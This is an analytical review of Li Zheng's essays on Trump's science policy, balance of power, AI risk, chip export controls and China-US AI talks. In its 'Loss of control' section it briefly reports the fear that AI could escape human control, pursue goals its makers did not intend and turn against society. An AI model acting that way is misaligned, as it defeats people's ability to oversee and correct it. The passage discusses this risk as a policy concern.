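In *How Trump Is Draining America’s Scientific Vitality* (2025), published that November, Li gave four causes for Trump's hostility to scientists:

- Trump believes that much research money serves a "woke" Democratic agenda, including diversity programmes and climate studies.
- He thinks scientists oppose him deliberately, and still resents Anthony Fauci, the immunologist whose assessments cast doubt on his response to COVID-19.
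- His supporters distrust science as an elite project, and their nationalism clashes with its openness to foreigners.
- He judges research as a businessman would, and so prefers industrial technology with quick returns to basic science.

The last of these is the most useful for explaining technology policy, because it explains why the administration promotes AI companies while trying to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF). It is also the least well supported, because Li puts the words "science is useless" in quotation marks as Trump's belief but does not say when Trump expressed it.

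In the third point, Li mistakenly calls Robert F. Kennedy Jr. the new director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Kennedy was Secretary of Health and Human Services, the department that contains the NIH, and Jay Bhattacharya was the NIH director. The error does not affect Li's argument about Kennedy's views on vaccines, but it understates Kennedy's authority.

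The administration says its changes repair science. In his May 2025 executive order on "gold standard" science, Trump blamed falling public trust on findings that other researchers could not reproduce and on agencies that had misused evidence. He told agencies to rely on research that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review. Many scientists have asked for the same things. Li called the order a pretext for political interference, and that worry has some basis because the order has political appointees oversee its enforcement.

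The Chinese science-policy researchers Zhu Xiangli, Wei Junfeng, Liu Xiaoping and colleagues (2025) put more weight on security than Li does. In *国家安全导向下的科研治理转型*, they described a shift from open collaboration to research governed by national security, including political vetting. This explains some restrictions on foreigners better than Li's account of populism does, since security checks on Chinese students were already tight under Biden.

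#### A more closed system

Li predicted that American science would become more inward-looking and a less reliable partner, and that companies would gain influence over it as scientists left universities for industry. Consistent with the predicted turn inward, the NSF announced plans in July 2026 for a "research security policy" in fiscal 2027 that would limit whom its funded projects may collaborate with, according to Science and Technology Daily (July 2026). However, the China-US science agreement still covers basic research between the two governments.

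Research funding is a harder test. Zhu Xiangli and colleagues recorded that the administration proposed cutting the NIH's fiscal 2026 budget by about $19 billion, or 41 percent, and the NSF's by 55 percent. Congress did not accept cuts on that scale, so the proposals are good evidence of what the White House wanted but not of what laboratories received. Freezes and cancelled grants can still do damage when the overall budget is stable, and Koizumi warned that if federal research weakened, private investment could not make up for it.

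#### A loss of scientists

Li also predicted a long-term brain drain, with China as a possible destination. In 2021, Li had warned that American research spending would draw talent away from China.

The essay's main evidence is a claim, credited to the journal *Nature*, that 75 percent of US scientists were thinking of leaving the country. The figure describes the more than 1,600 people who answered a March 2025 poll, which *Nature* promoted through its website, social media and email newsletter. Scientists who were angry or afraid had more reason to respond than those who were content, so the result cannot be applied to all US scientists. The poll also measured intentions. Leaving requires a job offer, a visa and often a partner willing to move, and Li gives no figure for scientists who had actually left.

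Li ended by recalling the European scientists who moved to the United States before the Second World War and helped build the atomic bomb, and suggested that history was repeating itself. Many of those scientists were fleeing persecution or war, which are much stronger reasons to emigrate than lost grants. The comparison shows how much a country can gain from an exodus, but it is weak evidence that one will happen.

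### Balance of power and uncertainty

Li's most theoretical essay, *Trump Sees Power Balance His Way* (2026), responds to the National Security Strategy of December 2025 and the National Defense Strategy. Both documents refer repeatedly to a balance of power, an arrangement in which no state becomes strong enough to dominate the others. Li noted that powers tend to adopt the idea when they can no longer carry every burden alone, and thought the United States had reached that point.

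Other Chinese analysts were less convinced that American aims had changed. Perry World House's *U.S.-China Relations in the Age of Trump* quotes one who saw only "a shift in the method of hegemony".

Li argued that Trump's version of the balance of power differs from the classical one in three ways. First, it is selective. Washington accepts competition in some regions but claims the Western Hemisphere for itself under the "Donroe Doctrine", a play on Donald and the Monroe Doctrine. Li compared this to a property developer separating core assets from parcels he would sell. Second, it relies on force. Washington presses allies to arm and sells them the weapons, and their neighbours feel threatened and arm too. Third, it lacks the institutions that made earlier balances predictable, such as communication channels, agreements for handling crises and some recognition of each side's core interests.

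The first departure is smaller than Li suggests. Britain, Li's own example, encouraged the European powers to check one another while it ruled an empire elsewhere. American advocates of "offshore balancing", such as John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, likewise favor combining dominance in the Western Hemisphere with balancing abroad.

Li also blurs a standard distinction by likening the military strategy of "denial defense" to mutual assured destruction. Denial deters by convincing an attacker that the attack will fail, whereas mutual assured destruction deters by threatening punishment afterwards. Denial could still lead to an arms race, since weapons meant to block an attack can also look threatening.

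Li's argument depends mainly on the point about institutions. In Li's view, a balance works when states manage uncertainty, because each must judge what the others will tolerate. Trump deliberately creates uncertainty to gain leverage, and any arrangement he makes can be revised, overturned or traded. Li concluded that this would bring tactical gains but much greater strategic losses.

Lu and Shang (2026), in *U.S.-China Security Relations Set for Four More Years of Stability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month earlier. They expected Trump's retreat towards offshore balancing to keep security relations steady, because neither country was prepared for instability. But they called the retreat a gamble that depended on allies becoming stronger while still trusting American guarantees, and the arms race Li describes is one way it could fail.

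Events since March 2026 count partly against Li's argument. Trump and Xi kept meeting, and in September their governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, the sort of institution that Li said was missing. The chip trade fits Li's argument better. Washington banned the H20 chip, allowed it again for a price and then approved a much stronger one, which gave Chinese buyers good reason to look for domestic suppliers. Brookings likewise found that Trump's mixture of conciliation and pressure made Beijing more sceptical about the aims of American policy. But uncertainty cannot fully explain China's pursuit of domestic chips, because the country was already spending heavily on its own semiconductors during Trump's first term.

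Li did not say when Trump's approach should fail or what would count as failure. That could mean that regional balances break down, or only that the next president drops the policy. The second would be much weaker evidence for Li's theory, since new presidents often abandon their predecessors' strategies.

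## What does Li say about AI risk and China-US cooperation?

Li has written two essays mainly about the risks of AI, both for China-US Focus. The first, from April 2023, is mostly about jobs and social stability, and the second, from January 2024, also covers the possibility that AI escapes human control. In a third piece on AI, published in Chinese in February 2026, Li treats AI as a contest over supply chains and does not discuss safety.

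### The April 2023 article

Li wrote *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (2023) in response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had just brought AI into ordinary households. Li thought such systems had huge business prospects but could put people out of work, unsettle parts of society and create new security threats. Li mentioned loss of control only as other people's fear, noting that Elon Musk and others had urged countries to protect human control and restrict research on more advanced AI. This probably refers to the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Li did not take a side on the appeal, but treated it as a sign that Americans understood the technology's dangers as well as its benefits.

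Li was most struck by the speed of progress. The essay says that GPT models went through four versions in less than five years, and wrongly claims that each was more than a hundred times as efficient as the last. GPT-2 had about 13 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the first GPT, and GPT-3 had about 117 times as many as GPT-2. The number of parameters also measures a model's size, not its efficiency.

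Developing countries faced the hardest choice, in Li's view. They could wait and learn from richer countries' mistakes, but they might then fall behind and become the first victims when machines replaced workers. Li's answer was Chinese policy since 2019, summarised in four principles:

- AI should serve people and stay under human control.
- It should fit national development plans.
- Regulation should come before rapid growth.
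- All countries should share the benefits, without technical barriers between them.

This part of the essay explains government policy more than it analyses it. Li does not consider how the principles might conflict. For example, Li wrote that China would not let AI applications endanger "national security, social stability or people's rights", but a rule that protects stability by limiting what a chatbot may discuss can also restrict its users' rights.

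Li also predicted that ChatGPT would not change China's plans for its AI industry, which was strong in autonomous driving and machine vision but had barely started on large language models. China has since moved much further into language models. In 2026 a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. It was then the largest open model in the world, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026).

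### Near, medium and long term

Li (2024) wrote *Navigating the Complex World of AI* two months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco to start government talks on AI. Li thought the two countries would find it harder to cooperate on AI's dangers than they had on climate change and cybersecurity, for different reasons in the near, medium and long term. Li accepted that heated disputes on those two subjects had ended in practical cooperation, but argued against an American view that the countries could likewise compete over AI and still cooperate on its dangers.

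Nobody can reliably measure AI's risks and benefits in the near term. But governments can see how large the benefits might be, and none wants to fall behind, so they treat the risks as secondary and resist rules as binding as those on climate change and cybercrime. Li concluded that other countries would not press China and the United States very hard to cooperate on AI. On climate, by contrast, low-lying island states have pressed the large emitters for decades.

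The medium-term problem is that AI depends heavily on open-source code and models, which anyone may use and modify. Many advances come from scientists in several countries building on one another's ideas. Li expected these "transnational tech elites" to shape AI more directly than countries or companies would. Agreements between governments and self-regulation by companies would then miss much of what mattered, and dangers would be hard to trace to their source.

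Li saw "a great and sudden strategic risk" in the long term. A dangerous breakthrough might surprise every regulator, whereas climate change has given governments decades of warning.

Li's contrast with cybersecurity is weaker. Hackers often work outside governments and companies, much of the internet runs on open-source software, and a serious attack can come without warning. Li also overstates how binding climate rules are. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own emissions target and has no penalty for missing it, so even quite a loose AI agreement could match it.

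Li's near-term forecast has held up fairly well. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's position is some evidence against Li's claim that countries in general resist rules, though China gives up little by supporting a global framework while Washington is blocking one.

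The medium-term forecast has been less accurate, because companies and states have kept more influence over AI than Li expected. Open models have created some of the cross-border ties he described. In July 2026 nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to their government to oppose limits on the use of Chinese open-source AI, according to Li Yan, Li Zheng's colleague at CICIR. But those start-ups are companies, and so are the developers of the largest models, because a loose network of scientists can't afford the computing power to train one. Governments decide which of those companies may buy the best chips.

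### Loss of control

In the 2024 essay, Li attributes to "some experts" the view that the biggest risk is AI getting out of control, spreading and destroying human societies. Li also cites a United Nations advisory body's finding that nobody can draw up a complete list of AI's risks. The warning about sudden breakthroughs is Li's own, as is the statement that AI "may be turned to oppose human society" and that this would instantly cancel all its benefits.

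Li therefore treats loss of control as a real possibility, but does not personally call it the biggest risk or estimate how likely it is. The essay also does not explain how it would happen. The phrase "may be turned" could describe a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or people who use a system against others. Better training methods might prevent the first problem but would not stop a hostile user.

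Chinese leaders now discuss the subject openly. In July 2026 Xi called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that studies catastrophic AI risk. It would be a stretch to call Li's essay an early sign of that speech, since his 2023 article had already listed human control among the aims of Chinese policy.

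### Do export controls make AI safer?

Li ended the 2024 essay by telling Washington that AI's most important risks "don't come from international competition" and that export controls "simply cannot eliminate strategic risks". Li also argued against splitting the world's AI research into separate systems, because some work might then go unnoticed by regulators and even leading scientists.

The strongest opposing argument is that fewer chips in China could lower the chance of disaster. The newsletter writer Joe presented this argument with Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. Drexel and Kelley had warned in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that China was "flirting with AI catastrophe".

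Their case assumes that a chip shortage delays China's most capable models. It also assumes that the delay makes the world safer, either because Chinese developers would have been less careful than their rivals or because somebody uses the extra time to improve safety.

Good evidence supports the first assumption. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It reports that one Chinese company would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, with less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produced. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, trained that model on Nvidia chips.

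The second assumption is harder to establish. If the main danger is a system that its own makers cannot control, it could arise in either country, and export controls limit the chip supply of only one of them. Slowing the Chinese programme would not prevent an accident in an American laboratory, and this is the best point in Li's favour.

Export controls may also increase China's determination to develop advanced AI. Charles Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argued that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to develop AI by deepening the dependence behind them. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concluded that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI. Even if both are right, controls could still slow China down, since a country can want advanced AI more and still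 lack the chips to build it.

The word "eliminate" also makes Li's claim too easy to defend. Almost no safety measure eliminates a risk. Supporters of controls need to show only that the controls reduce it, a claim Li does not address.

Two of Li's own arguments also raise problems for the conclusion. Li wrote that governments neglect AI's risks because they fear falling behind, which makes international competition one cause of the danger. Li could have argued that export controls intensify this race and make both countries less careful, but the essay does not. Li also wrote that open-source work makes risks hard to trace. That is a reason to control chips, because a few companies make them and governments can count them, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

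The same problem weakens the case against splitting AI research. Sharing research lets more experts notice a danger, but it also spreads dangerous methods. Li's argument is strongest for exchanges about how to test models and prevent accidents, where each country benefits when the other is careful, and much weaker for sharing everything.

Li's position on export controls is close to the official one. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a People's Daily commentary under a pen name that the Communist Party's newspaper uses for its views on foreign policy, condemned chip restrictions and warned against an "AI iron curtain". Li Yan argued in October 2026 that rival blocs would fragment the rules on AI and magnify its risks. Li Zheng's essay is therefore a good guide to how Chinese institutions argue about export controls, but the shared position is not independent evidence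 that the argument is right.

### The February 2026 article on Pax Silica

Li's latest known statement on AI is *美式“硅和平”的明牌与暗棋* (2026), which Huanqiu published on 26 February as part of a round table with scholars from two other institutes. The byline lists Li as deputy director of CICIR's Institute of American Studies (美国研究所副所长), which shows that Li has moved into management since 2021. The byline is much better evidence of Li's current position than the undated label on China-US Focus, but it does not give Li's research rank.

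The article is about Pax Silica, a US initiative from December 2025 that brings together countries with leading technology companies or other useful resources to secure the AI supply chain. The initiative covers minerals, energy, manufacturing, chips, data centres and logistics. Li believed that China was clearly the main target, although Washington had not said so.

Li thought the American method had changed since Biden, whose "small yard, high fence" policy tried to block China at a few critical points. Pax Silica instead aims to reorganise the whole industry around the United States, so that other countries' investments and rules tie them to American technology for a long time. Export controls remain the foundation, but Li thought Washington now used them as "policy building blocks" (政策积木) that it could assemble and take apart at will. The November 2026 limits on rented computing power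 fit that description, since the administration added them while still offering licences for the H200.

Li advised China to find more partners abroad and gain a greater say in technical standards and governance. Otherwise, even if China avoided being cut off, it might have to pay more to compete under other countries' rules. Li presented governance here as a source of advantage over a rival, whereas in the 2024 essay it was a way for China and the United States to limit a common danger. Li's priorities may have changed, but the article was also about industrial policy and written for Chinese readers, so the lack of discussion of safety does not show that Li had stopped worrying about it.

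### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

The talks agreed on in San Francisco began in Geneva in May 2024. Officials discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it, according to Sun Chenghao (2026) in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, called this the leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security.

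The governments then stopped holding official AI talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted in September 2026 that more than two years had passed since Geneva. The long gap is consistent with Li's earlier warning that export controls would worsen the atmosphere for dialogue. But the United States also changed presidents during those years, so the gap is not proof that the controls caused it.

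Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Washington had not lifted its chip controls, and the US trade representative said the two sides did not discuss them. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) explained that Beijing no longer treated relief from the controls as a top priority. Li's 2024 essay had assumed that China would continue to want American technology.

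#### Was the September 2026 round the first?

Chinese and American officials discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States. The two governments had held their first AI dialogue in Geneva, so some reports that called the September talks the "first" were right only in a narrow sense. China's commerce ministry said the talks were the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, had described the planned talks as the first dedicated to AI safety since Trump returned to office.

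Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Both include a promise of another exchange in or by November 2026, but neither sets a schedule after that. It is too early to call the arrangement permanent. Sun wrote that Geneva had made AI a "standing item" in talks between the governments, but they did not meet on it again for two years.

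The incident channel suits the sudden risks Li described because the governments can set it up without predicting what will go wrong. But it will work only if they know when to use it. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun and Zhou Bo, both of Tsinghua University, asked for clear rules on which incidents require notification. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

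#### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of that promise is unclear because, in the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied it to "any military decisions" and later only to major operations. He did not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue.

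The summit is evidence against Li's view that export controls would obstruct cooperation on AI. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is the American position that Li criticised in 2024. But the agreement was a limited test of that position, because it required neither country to give up an advantage in developing AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the harder disputes, over AI chips and export controls, remained unresolved.

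Li had also wanted scientists, universities and think tanks to talk more about AI. Some of these exchanges are older than the official ones. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution began theirs in October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), more than four years before the governments met in Geneva.
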